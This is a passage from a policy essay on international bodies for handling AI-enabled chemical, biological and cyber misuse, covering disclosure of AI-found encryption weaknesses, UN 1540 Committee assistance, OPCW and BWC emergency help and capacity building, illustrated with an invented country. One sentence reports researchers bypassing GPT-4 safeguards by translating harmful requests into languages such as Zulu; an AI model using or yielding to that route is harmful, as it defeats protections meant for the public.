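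Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him and that he could not give precise details. Asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora in *Digital security*. Those are two of the most widely used cryptographic methods. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a common form of elliptic curve cryptography. These statements gave anyone trying to find an attack a good idea of where to look, even though none of them revealed one.

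Other governments knew much less than Washington. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. The NCSC publicly advised organisations to keep to its existing timetable and finish the most urgent work by the start of 2031. European Union officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without reliable information, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"* ("The Americans are keeping the European Union 'in the dark'"), which summarises a Politico report. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel told Politico that he expected the key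 information to arrive late.

The public also confused these weaknesses with a separate set of Anthropic papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Anthropic gave those papers to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. The reviewers found that the attack in the papers required far too many resources to use in practice. But on 26 November, while the papers were still private, the journal Nature asked in a headline whether AI had cracked internet encryption.

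A worldwide body could have prevented some of this confusion. On 16 November, Anthropic could have told it that a paper on lattices was coming, that outsiders were checking it and that nobody needed to act yet. National contact points would then have had an answer ready when the rumours started.

The undisclosed weaknesses are a harder case. Once the US government had confirmed them, it could have told every member that they existed, that there was no immediate threat, and that each country should list its systems that use older encryption and replace them sooner. The agencies published roughly this on 2 December, so telling contact points a day or two earlier would have risked little. A few cryptographers with security clearance, from different regions, could have learned which algorithms were affected and confirmed the finding. Contact points didn't need to know the method, because countries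 could list and replace their systems without it.

It is less clear that the body should have told every member weeks earlier. A general warning might have set off a search for the flaw before anyone was ready. The body could have urged countries to hurry without giving a reason, but organisations have long heard that advice and, Gongora writes, typically ask whether they can wait a few more years. The US government also had a reason to delay, because the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and a flaw in other countries' encryption may be useful to it. There is no public evidence that this affected the timing, but if it did, a voluntary body could not have overruled the agency.

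Researchers can keep looking for flaws while disclosing them carefully. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports close coordination with governments over dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument does not depend on that. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies cited Goldwasser in their statement and appeared to be continuing the research. A reporting body should also separate how findings are disclosed from whether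 the research should continue, so that companies do not have another reason to stay silent.

### The risk of telling everyone

Countries with few experts gain the most from warnings, because they are least able to discover a threat themselves. But including them adds recipients, each of which might leak. If each of n members leaks a message with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1%, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of a leak, while a body of 193 has about an 86% chance. With q at 0.1%, the larger body's chance is still about 18%.

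A hostile member might use the information itself instead of leaking it. Since 2021 China has required companies that make or supply network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its software, and in 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm for leaking information from it. In 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It still sent them written descriptions, which is a simple form of tiered access.

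Supporters of wide membership can reply that most members need instructions more than explanations. The body could send every member only information that would be safe to publish, and give further detail to those who can act on it, such as the makers of the affected software. It could also set a date for sending the rest to every member, so that nothing stayed secret permanently. Powerful states may find many flaws on their own. If so, the danger added by telling them is smaller than the protection a small country gains from being told.

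These replies are convincing for most software flaws, although a government that learns of a flaw a week early may use that week to break into other countries' systems. They are weaker for biology and chemistry, because a leak could give a terrorist group a discovery it would never have made itself, and no software update will end the danger. A worldwide body should therefore share software fixes widely and quickly, but keep the details of dangerous biological and chemical findings within a small group for as long as they remain useful to an attacker. Smaller countries will resent this, especially if all the group's members come from countries with large AI companies.

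## Assistance on request and after an attack

A country may receive a clear warning and have nobody who can act on it. Most assistance begins when a state names a need. Marenia, the invented country, asked in its report for a lawyer to finish a draft rule on DNA orders and for training for two chemists. Other states and organisations then offer what they can, and a body such as the 1540 Committee tries to match offers to requests. The body cannot order anyone to help, so a request may wait indefinitely without anyone breaking a rule.

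### From request to delivery

Marenia's foreign ministry could request assistance by filling in the voluntary form that the 1540 Committee put online in January 2025 (1540 Committee, *What's New?*, 2025). The committee passes requests to possible providers and posts them on its website. On a companion form, it asks each provider to name someone who knows the offer well, so that the two sides can talk directly (1540 Committee, 2024).

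Suppose the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism takes up the request. It has been an official provider since 2019, according to its *Open briefing for Member States and international, regional and subregional organizations* (2025). The office and Marenia agree on dates and costs, and the lawyer arrives. The committee does not pay the lawyer or approve the draft. Marenia can tell the committee afterwards whether the help was useful, but states seldom do. Only two gave feedback on their requests during the 2024 reporting period, according to the United Nations.

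In June 2025 the committee counted 33 requests from 24 states to be matched with assistance providers, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). Another 11 states had asked the committee for help with a national report or action plan. By November, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering assistance, twice the number of matching requests counted in June, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Some of these offers may be out of date. In 2024 the committee asked every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers, and by the following August two states and one organisation had done so.

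The chair gave no figure for successful matches in either briefing, so a success rate can't be calculated from them. Some requests were still pending in February 2026, when regional officials met in Washington to map those from Latin America and the Caribbean, according to UNODA. New requests are rare. The committee received four that needed matching in 2024, and five of all kinds in 2025 up to mid-November.

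One reason may be that states can get help more easily elsewhere. The European Union's export control programme has worked with 53 countries. Together with its American counterpart, it helped Moldova pass a new trade control law and ran several workshops on a draft law for Vietnam. These examples come from *Domestic Controls*, by Paile-Calvo and the US Office of Export Control Cooperation (2024), who help run the two programmes and naturally describe their successes. Still, the examples suggest that Marenia might find its lawyer sooner by asking the European Union than by asking the United Nations.

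Marenia may also ask for help with the wrong gap. Its report showed that it had no rule on experiments that an AI system plans or runs, which could matter more than the DNA rule. The committee's experts are not allowed to tell a government which gap to close first. The Stimson Center explains that priorities therefore depend on what a state cares about and where it can most easily find support. A body dealing with AI-enabled misuse would need permission to give that advice, because few governments know enough about AI to write a good request without it.

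### The deadlock in New York

In August 2025 the committee's chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Security Council that members had not yet adopted a programme of work for the year, and that the committee needed to fill vacant expert posts. Alfaro had become chair only at the end of May, because Council members had spent five months arguing over who should chair their committees. The committee never agreed on a programme for 2025. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat who works on the committee, told UNODA's newsletter that six versions had failed.

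The deadlock seems to have slowed the committee but not stopped it, though the effect on assistance is hard to measure. The committee held four formal meetings in 2025 up to mid-November, compared with seven in all of 2024. But it approved its first technical guide, on export controls, in September and held a training course in Panama for national contact points in December. Countries could still send requests.

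Members settled the dispute over the programme early in 2026. Britain, the vice-chair, wrote a draft that avoided the subjects most likely to cause disagreement, and the committee adopted it with minor changes. The programme runs until 31 January 2027 and makes technical assistance one of its three priorities. Members will discuss the state of assistance requests every six months, which is reasonable for Marenia's draft rule but too slow to help a country that fears an attack within days.

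The committee still had no chair because of a dispute over a different committee, the one on Iran sanctions. Council members treat the chairs of all their committees as a single package, and Russia and China will not accept a package that includes the Iran committee because they believe those sanctions ended in October 2025. Britain, France and the United States say the sanctions are back in force. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes Colombia's compromise, under which the Iran committee would appoint its chair separately. Most members accepted it, but Russia and China objected because it required a meeting of a committee they do not recognise.

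By then the Council had gone without agreed chairs for longer than at any time since 1979, when it began recording them in this way. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the ten elected members and the five about to join them protested publicly in August. The members had still not agreed on chairs by 17 September, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The expert group was also short-handed.

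Whichever country holds the Council's monthly presidency has been standing in for the missing chairs, but it handles only urgent business. Security Council Report notes that a permanent chair is more likely to follow an issue through. Assistance requires this because somebody has to keep reminding providers about a request that nobody has taken up. Competition for donors' funds is also getting tougher, according to UN and regional officials who discussed joint projects in March 2026. Even with a chair and nine experts, the committee could not find Marenia a donor if the donors had run out of money.

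### Emergency help

A hospital treating many poisoned patients cannot wait for a matching service to find help. The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions both provide for emergency assistance, and the European Union has a reserve for cyber incidents, but these systems differ greatly in how much they arrange in advance.

| | Chemical: Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological: Article VII of the BWC | Cyber: EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
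|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any of 193 members | Any member | EU members and some associated countries |
| Who decides | Volunteer states on their own help; the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council on any more, by simple majority | The UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, for requests from EU members |
| Pledged in advance | Money, supply agreements or declared help | A general promise to assist | Contracts with private response firms, worth about €36 million over three years |
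| Speed | Volunteers hear within 12 hours; a vote on further help can take six days | No deadline | Answer due within 48 hours |

The six days under Article X are the sum of four time limits. The OPCW's Director-General has 24 hours to open an investigation and 72 hours to complete it. The Executive Council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to vote. Investigators can ask for more time. But volunteer states need not wait for the vote, and the Director-General can send emergency help at once if there is enough proof that there are victims of a chemical attack.

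Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so even help that sets out after 12 hours will be too late for the first victims, who depend on the antidotes already in the local hospital. Foreign teams are more useful for decontaminating buildings, preparing for a second attack and identifying the poison.

In 2018, attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Ten days after the attack, Britain asked the OPCW to check this finding, under a separate clause of the Convention that lets members request technical help. OPCW specialists took their own samples the following week, and on 12 April, 39 days after the attack, the organisation confirmed the British finding. It did not name a culprit because it had no authority to do so, but in June its members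 voted to let it help identify those behind chemical attacks.

Britain had one of the world's best chemical defence laboratories and needed a result that other governments would believe. Marenia would need to find out what the poison was, and a month would be far too long for its doctors to wait. The OPCW's samples would reveal the chemical, but not where the attackers learned to make it or whether an AI system had helped them.

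Article VII of the BWC provides for much less. Members undertake to help a country if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has put it in danger. A permanent member could veto that decision, even if it was the one accused. The treaty binds only states. If a local group made the pathogen with no government involved, it is unclear whether anyone has violated the treaty, unless the host country neglected its duty to prevent such work. No member has ever invoked the article.

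BWC members have softened the requirement for a Security Council decision by agreeing that states can send emergency help while the Council is still deliberating. In practice the World Health Organization would probably act first, since it can respond to an outbreak without knowing whether someone caused it, which helps when a deliberate outbreak looks natural for weeks. Article VII would be more useful if members dropped the need for a Council decision and agreed beforehand on who would send what, but they would have to do so unanimously.

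### Cyber incidents

No international organisation sends a response team to any country that reports a cyberattack. National response teams help one another through professional networks, and many victims hire a private firm. The EU's reserve of private firms is the closest equivalent to Article X, because the firms are already under contract when a request arrives. Countries outside the EU and its partners must rely on help from friendly countries.

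In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the government had to shut down its tax and customs systems. The president declared a national emergency in May. The United States, Spain and Microsoft were among those who sent advice or software. At the end of May another gang attacked the public health service. The finance ministry only began to restore its main tax systems in June. In 2023 the United States gave Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its defences.

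The help was generous, but it did not prevent the second attack, and the largest sum arrived long after the emergency. Costa Rica received this help because it was on good terms with rich countries and large companies. A government without those relationships would have had no procedure for getting help. The UN norm on responding to requests for assistance would have been of little use to it, because a state can meet that norm by replying politely without providing any help.

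AI makes the delay more harmful. An AI agent can work through the night and move from one hospital to the next before a foreign team sets off. Remote help is faster. A body could arrange it in advance by asking experts in several time zones to stay on call, with agreements already signed on confidentiality and access to the victim's systems.

### What a developer could do for a victim

Suppose the intruder in Marenia's hospital is an AI agent running on a commercial model. The model's developer can do some things that no government team can. It can find the account instructing the agent and cut it off, which might end the attack within minutes. It can preserve the logs, search them for other victims and work out what the agent took. It can also help the hospital's technicians analyse the attack. Ideally, it would approve national response teams in advance for less restricted access, so that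 safeguards do not block their analysis, as they did at Hugging Face.

No treaty obliges a company to do any of this. The closest is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which binds governments and has about 80 members. Each member must be able to order companies on its territory to preserve computer data. If another member asks, it must have the data preserved for at least 60 days while the formal request for the data goes through. That formal request often takes months. Russia and China are not members.

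The law may prevent a company from helping even if it wants to. An exception in American law allows communications providers to hand over messages voluntarily when someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but only to American authorities. It is also debatable whether the law applies to chatbots at all. Marenia's police might therefore have to ask the FBI to obtain the conversations for them. Cutting off an account is much easier, because a company's terms of use normally allow it.

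The company also has to know who is asking. In 2021 hackers posed as police officers, sent forged emergency requests to Apple and Meta, and obtained customers' addresses and phone numbers. An AI company that receives an urgent message at night from a small country's police has good reason to hesitate. An assistance and reporting body could help at little cost because it already keeps a list of national contact points. It could confirm within minutes that the request is genuine and pass it to a duty officer at the company.

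Marenia should probably make its requests in stages. It would first ask the company to preserve the records, which reveals nothing about anyone. It would then ask a yes-or-no question: whether any account had contacted the hospital's servers. If the answer was yes, Marenia could ask the company to block the account, and could seek the user's name and conversations through the courts. A company might agree to the early steps within the hour even if its lawyers resisted handing over the name and conversations. If the agent runs on an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines, there is no account to block, and the developer can only advise on how its model behaves.

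### Requests and offers that can backfire

A country that asks for help admits a weakness. This does little harm when Marenia asks for a lawyer to help draft legislation, since anyone can already read its laws and see what is missing. But the 1540 Committee posts requests online, and a local group that read a request for nerve agent antidotes would learn that the hospitals had none. The committee could publish only the general subject and give the details to providers that asked for them. All 15 members of the Security Council sit on the committee, though, and they would still see the details. A government that did not want a hostile neighbour's ally to read them would have to approach a donor privately, and the committee would not know about the gap.

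Sometimes the government asking for help is itself a suspect. In March 2013 Syria asked the United Nations to investigate a chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, which it blamed on rebels. UN inspectors reached Damascus in August. Three days later, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Ghouta. The inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who. Many governments blamed Syria's forces. Turning down Syria's request would have kept the inspectors away from the evidence. An assistance body should be willing to send doctors, antidotes and investigators even to a government suspected of an attack. It should refuse help that the government could turn against others, such as the chat records of people it calls terrorists.

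Training is harder to judge, because it can equip the people it is meant to stop. A careful teacher can show Marenia's two chemists how to recognise the signs of nerve agent production without teaching them to carry it out. This does not work in cyber security, where learning to find a flaw teaches most of what is needed to exploit it. Software can raise the same problem. UNODA's 1540 support unit has proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify goods that need an export licence, and is looking for partners and money. The tool could help customs officers stop a shipment, but it could also help a smuggler find a similar part that needs no licence. Limiting the tool to named officials and recording their searches would reduce this risk, though a corrupt official could still run a search for a smuggler.

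Donors usually get something in return for their help. The US military's Cyber Command sends teams, by invitation, to look for intruders in other countries' networks, and it learns about the intruders' methods in the process. One team went to Albania after hackers linked to Iran disrupted government services there in July 2022. It gave Albania expert help while giving the United States early knowledge of tools the hackers might use against Americans. That seems a fair exchange, but many countries would refuse to let a foreign military search their government systems.

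An AI company might similarly offer free analysis of an attack on condition that it can keep the victim's data to train its models, or that the government buys its products. A government has little bargaining power during an emergency, so the matching body could require providers to state their conditions when they register an offer. Marenia could then compare them before an emergency. Some conditions, such as audits or rules on storing dangerous equipment safely, protect everyone, and Marenia should accept them. If a provider demanded exclusive rights to the hospital's records, the body could refuse to list the offer, though Marenia could still accept it privately.

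## Building national capacity in advance

Foreign experts who arrive after an attack can do little in a country that has no people or facilities for them to work with. A visiting chemist needs a laboratory, and an AI developer that offers to search its logs needs someone in the country to tell it what to look for.

### What a country needs

The police in the laptop case first need a law that lets them act. If the penal code punishes only possessing or using a chemical weapon, the laptop's owner may have committed no crime, since the group has only a workshop and a plan. Prosecutors therefore need a law that makes it a crime to prepare an attack. The police also need the power to copy the conversations and to ask the developer to preserve its records.

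A national contact point is the cheapest part of national capacity to build. It needs a telephone, a few people who take turns covering nights, and a current list of contacts in the police, the hospitals and the larger AI companies.

A forensic laboratory takes much longer to build. Its staff have to identify what is in the bottles in the workshop and keep records that a court will accept. The instruments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and are useless without trained operators, spare parts and reliable electricity. A small country could instead arrange in advance to send samples to a neighbour, though the results would arrive in time only for a trial, not for treating patients. For biological attacks, an ordinary public health laboratory does much of the testing, because a released pathogen would probably first be detected in sick people.

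To respond to cyberattacks, a country needs an incident response team, whose specialists take reports of intrusions, warn others who may be vulnerable and help victims recover. The World Bank (2025) compares such teams to firefighters.

It is less clear that every country needs people who can test AI models. Finding out whether a leading model helps with nerve agents takes rare expertise and the developer's cooperation, and a few institutes could do it for everyone. Marenia could more usefully check whether models refuse dangerous requests in its own languages, which a foreign institute might never test. In 2023, researchers at Brown University often got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, though newer models may do better. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a report on this kind of capacity on 22 November 2026. It found that countries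 are closing gaps in their ability to check that systems are safe across languages and cultures, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026) ("Guterres warns of growing AI 'risks'").

### Five hundred teams against six

High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies. He gave these figures before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November 2026. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill took them from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The bank also compiled data on response teams by region and income group for its 2024 note *Digital First Responders*.

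The World Bank classes fewer than 90 economies as high-income, so most of the 500 teams must belong to companies, universities or parts of a government rather than to whole countries. The low-income group has about 25 members, and more than six countries recently in it have announced a national team, including Rwanda, Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique, Burkina Faso, Togo and Sierra Leone. The low-income count therefore probably covers only teams that meet some standard, such as membership of an international association.

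The totals differ by 83 to one. Measured per country, the gap is roughly 25 to one, which is still very large. The comparison also leaves out middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live, and counts all teams equally, regardless of size.

The gap could matter more as poor countries use more AI, because each new system gives attackers another target. The World Bank encourages these countries to adopt AI and adapt it to local needs, such as medical screening and advice to farmers. Gill tells Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that AI risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from the most advanced models.

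### Who is paying for capacity

Cyber security has the most established programmes. The World Bank supported 64 countries between 2014 and 2024, and response teams were central to that work. Countries that have set up national teams include Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, according to the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, assesses whether countries are ready for a national team and helps them start one. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, based in The Hague, puts governments that want help in touch with donors.

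These programmes began well before AI agents could break into systems by themselves. Much of what they teach still applies, since a hospital would restore its systems from the same backups after an attack by an AI agent or a person. But a team that works office hours and shares warnings by weekly email is too slow to counter an agent that operates around the clock.

The UN's newer effort concerns AI in general. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN's AI capacity-building network has 27 centres in five regions, and that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Bridgetown summit he had also proposed a global fund. In February 2026 Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the fund, about thirty times the OPCW's annual budget, but the fund was still a proposal in November.

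Even if donors paid the full amount, only part of it would go towards preventing attacks. Developing countries also want computing power, data and training to use AI in schools and clinics, and one of the summit's two roundtables was about their fear of missing out. A finance minister deciding whether to fund a tutoring system or a forensic laboratory will often, and reasonably, choose the tutoring system.

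### The OPCW group's two proposals

The OPCW already trains chemists, customs officers and emergency workers. In March 2026 its working group on AI proposed adding a training programme on AI for member states. The programme would:

- inform governments about the latest AI capabilities
- teach officials to recognise misuse, both malicious and accidental
- help countries decide who owns sensitive data and who may see it
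- help them keep that data accurate and secure
- promote AI simulations for chemical safety and emergency response
- share good practice on using AI in chemical production and research

Only the second item deals directly with someone like the owner of the laptop. The two items on data mainly help a government prepare its declarations and use AI itself. Not every country could afford the whole programme, and the OPCW group recommends starting with basic data governance and training in recognising misuse. For AI-enabled misuse, the training should come before the data work, because a well-organised database will not help an official who cannot recognise a suspicious case.

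The second proposal is twinning, in which a state with advanced AI capabilities works with one that is just developing them. The OPCW has paired chemical laboratories in a similar way since 2002. People from an experienced laboratory visit a less experienced one, assess its work, mentor its staff and help with equipment. In the AI version, the stronger partner might provide training, software, datasets and computing time. The weaker partner would explain its needs and obstacles, which might be as basic as an unreliable power supply. The group also suggests joint projects and a shared store of anonymised data open to all members.

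Partners in laboratory twinning can see whether the mentoring worked because the OPCW regularly sends laboratories samples and asks them to identify the relevant chemicals. A laboratory must do well in three consecutive tests before the OPCW will designate it to analyse inspectors' samples. AI twinning would lack this check because nobody has an equivalent test for recognising AI misuse, but the OPCW could write one. It could send each national authority invented chat logs and purchase records, a few of them from a fictional attacker, and count how often officials identified the attacker and how often they accused an innocent chemist.

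Choosing an advanced partner could be awkward for a small state, which may decide for diplomatic reasons. The obvious candidates are the United States and the European Union, which paid for the working group's activities, and China, which hosted one of its meetings in Shanghai. The state may also end up with software that only its partner can maintain.

Neither recommendation includes a budget, a donor or a start date. OPCW members approved the 2026 budget before the group reported, so any work in 2026 would have had to use voluntary contributions or money for existing training. The current laboratory programme teaches chemical analysis, and the AI version is still a recommendation.

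### The BWC's cooperation mechanism

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are negotiating a more elaborate arrangement. Under the treaty's Article X, which is unrelated to Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members commit to sharing equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Many developing countries regard this as the benefit they receive in return for joining, and have long complained that the treaty has no body to carry it out. In 2022, members asked a working group to design one. The table shows the design from the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), and the last column shows what members had not settled in 2026.

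| Part | Who takes part | What it would do | Unsettled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering group | 20 member states from all regions | Review proposals and recommend a set of projects | What role donors would have |
| Advisory group | All members, for up to a day at their annual meeting | Approve the projects as a single package | Whether it "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation |
| Trust fund | Voluntary donors | Pay for the projects | Whether donors other than member states may contribute |
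| Support unit | The BWC's existing small staff, with additions | Advise applicants and administer the fund | How many people to add |

Suppose Marenia wants to train its public health laboratory to recognise an engineered pathogen. It would write a proposal with the support unit's advice, and the steering group would check that no other donor was already paying for the same training. If the steering group recommended the project, the proposal would go into the package for the next annual meeting. The draft encourages recipients to pay 10% of a project's cost, or 5% if they are among the least developed countries or small island states. On a $200,000 project, Marenia's share would be $20,000, and it could supply half of that in kind, such as rooms and equipment. The fund would release its money only after receiving that share, and Marenia would have to file a final report that other members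 could read.

This could easily take a year. The single package stops a government from blocking only a rival's project. But if members decide by consensus, a government that feels strongly enough about one project could hold up all the others.

The fund could pay for work to prevent the misuse of biology and counter bioterrorism, but this work would compete for money with disease surveillance, student exchanges and the general development of biotechnology. Some of those would also help against an attack, since a laboratory that quickly diagnoses a natural outbreak will also be quicker to diagnose a deliberate one.

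### The August session

The working group met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, says that delegates at first refused in the formal meeting to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Brazil's Frederico Meyer, adjourned early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The pace improved the next day, although delegates had to work out whether "biannually" in an old decision meant twice a year or every two years. The text in the other five official languages made clear that it meant every two years.

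The dispute over money was harder to settle. India recalled that the original idea was to fund the mechanism from members' compulsory dues, and that supporters had accepted voluntary contributions as a compromise. If the fund depends on voluntary contributions, it makes sense to accept as many donors as possible, and almost everyone who spoke on the second day wanted to admit donors that are not member states. The United States objected but did not make its reasons clear. The Netherlands had warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not, so a rule that excluded the EU might deprive the fund of both donors.

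Donors also expect some say in how their money is spent. The October 2025 draft would let a state or international organisation observe and speak in the steering group if it supplied at least 10% of the fund's target, while companies, foundations and universities would have to supply 20%. An AI developer that paid this much might bring useful expertise, but it would also gain influence over projects that might use its products. France and Sweden disagreed about the donors' role, and India suggested moving donors that are not member states to the larger advisory group. Canada and South Africa led informal talks on the fund and the steering group. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, South Africa told the closing meeting that they had found no consensus.

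Members disagree about whether the bodies they are creating should decide by consensus, as the working group does. Meyer set the question aside for most of the week, but in the closing meeting Russia asked to keep a disputed paragraph in brackets because of its link to consensus. A government that fears being outvoted has an obvious reason to want a veto. But a veto seems out of proportion to the risk for a fund that pays for laboratory training, and the deadlocks in the 1540 Committee suggest that it could block the fund's decisions.

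The negotiations were meant to address countries' lack of capacity, but that same lack made it hard for some delegations to participate fully. Outside donors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend, yet some delegations had only one person for most of the week. On the third day, five small groups met at the same time, and even Australia said it had been unable to follow them all.

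By the end of the session, members had accepted 93.5% of the text, at least informally. They had accepted about half in December 2025, as CBW Events reported at the time, and about 70% in February, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The percentage is a poor guide to how close they are to a deal, because they still have to settle who pays and who decides, among other issues. The accepted paragraphs are also provisional, and members can reopen any of them if they fail to agree on the whole report.

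The working group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*, so the outcome was unknown as of 5 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group agrees, money would not follow immediately, because a review conference in 2027 would still have to adopt the mechanism, choose the steering group's members, set a target for the fund and ask for pledges.

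### Activities and results

Most of the figures that capacity programmes publish measure activity. The OPCW counts the experts it trains, the World Bank counts the countries it supports, and the UN counts the centres in its network. These counts do not measure whether anyone detected or prevented an attack. Trained staff may also leave the relevant job, as when a customs officer passes a course and moves to the tax office a year later.

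Ghana has a slightly better measure. The World Bank helped it set up a national response team and a cyber security authority, and people have used the resulting contact point to report cybercrime more than 50,000 times. This shows that people know about the service and think it is worth contacting. The count would be much more informative if Ghana also published how many reports led to a blocked payment, a repaired system or an arrest.

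Chemical and biological attacks are so rare that counting the ones prevented is almost impossible. If an average country suffers one every 50 years and training halves the risk, donors who trained 50 countries and left another 50 alone could expect five attacks in the first group and ten in the second over ten years. But if training had no effect, 15 attacks would still split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the donors still would not know whether their programme had worked.

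Evaluators can judge a country's capacity sooner by measuring how well it handles more common events. The 7-1-7 target in public health is to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first response within another seven. Researchers applied it to 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and reported in 2023 that about half met the detection target but only 27% met all three. A donor could measure a country this way before and after a programme. A similar target for cyber incidents would need to be set in hours instead of days.

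Ratings of a country's institutions are less reliable. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in readiness for epidemics, and both then lost a great many people to Covid-19. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that better-rated countries did have lower excess mortality. So the index measured something real about countries' capacity, but not whether leaders would use it.

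Cyber attacks are common enough that researchers can test training against them in experiments. Grant Ho and colleagues tested anti-phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a large American health provider over eight months, using fake emails designed to trick them into clicking. The failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained ones. If Marenia's hospital had judged such a course by the number of certificates issued, it would have considered it a success. The study covered one kind of training for ordinary staff, and teaching specialists to restore a network may work much better. But the result is a good reason for donors to test a course before they pay for it in 64 countries.

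None of these evaluations dealt with AI-enabled misuse. The cheapest first test would be an unannounced exercise in which a donor sends a realistic false alert to a country's contact point and records how long the alert takes to reach someone who can act on it.

### Whether training arms attackers

Training can equip attackers, and has done so before. Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's biological weapons programme, earned a doctorate in Britain. Reuters reported in 2019 that American contractors had helped the United Arab Emirates build a cyber security unit that later hacked activists and journalists.

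The same worry lies behind one of the oldest disputes in the BWC. Countries that export laboratory equipment want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals they consider unfair. In August, members agreed on one paragraph about transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had said, which left the dispute unsettled. The draft mechanism would require every project to be consistent with the treaty's ban on weapons, but a government secretly breaking the ban could easily write a proposal that complied.

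AI affects the strength of this objection differently in each field. In cyber security, attackers can now get much of the skill they need from a model, so refusing to train Marenia's response team would do little to hold them back and would leave the country's hospitals undefended. Laboratory biology still depends heavily on practical experience, which the novices in the Boston trial lacked and which a hands-on course in growing viruses would provide.

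Donors should be generous with cyber training and more careful with practical biology. Customs officers and prosecutors don't need laboratory skills, and most laboratory staff can learn to diagnose a disease using harmless or inactivated samples. Donors can check the backgrounds of the few who have to handle live pathogens and train them in a licensed laboratory that records their work. A government that wanted weapons could still choose its own people for the course, so donors would also have to be willing to turn some governments down.

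## Existing organisations, a new UN framework or smaller groups

An office must handle reports, alerts, requests for help and training courses, and governments have four realistic options for providing one. They could give new tasks to the OPCW, the BWC's support unit and the 1540 Committee. They could set up a new framework or agency at the United Nations, or build on the network of national institutes that test AI models. Or a few governments and developers could make their own arrangement and let others join later.

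Two invented cases help to compare these options. In the cyber case, a developer in California notices at two in the morning that a customer is directing an AI agent inside the computers at Marenia's hospital. The developer can close the account, but the customer may have left other ways in, so the hospital's technicians need to know that night. In the biological case, the same developer finds that someone in Marenia has been asking for six days how to keep a dangerous virus alive in cell culture, and has mentioned a freezer at the university. The person may be a doctoral student, but the Marenian police should still hear about it within days, from someone who can tell them whether the questions show real skill.

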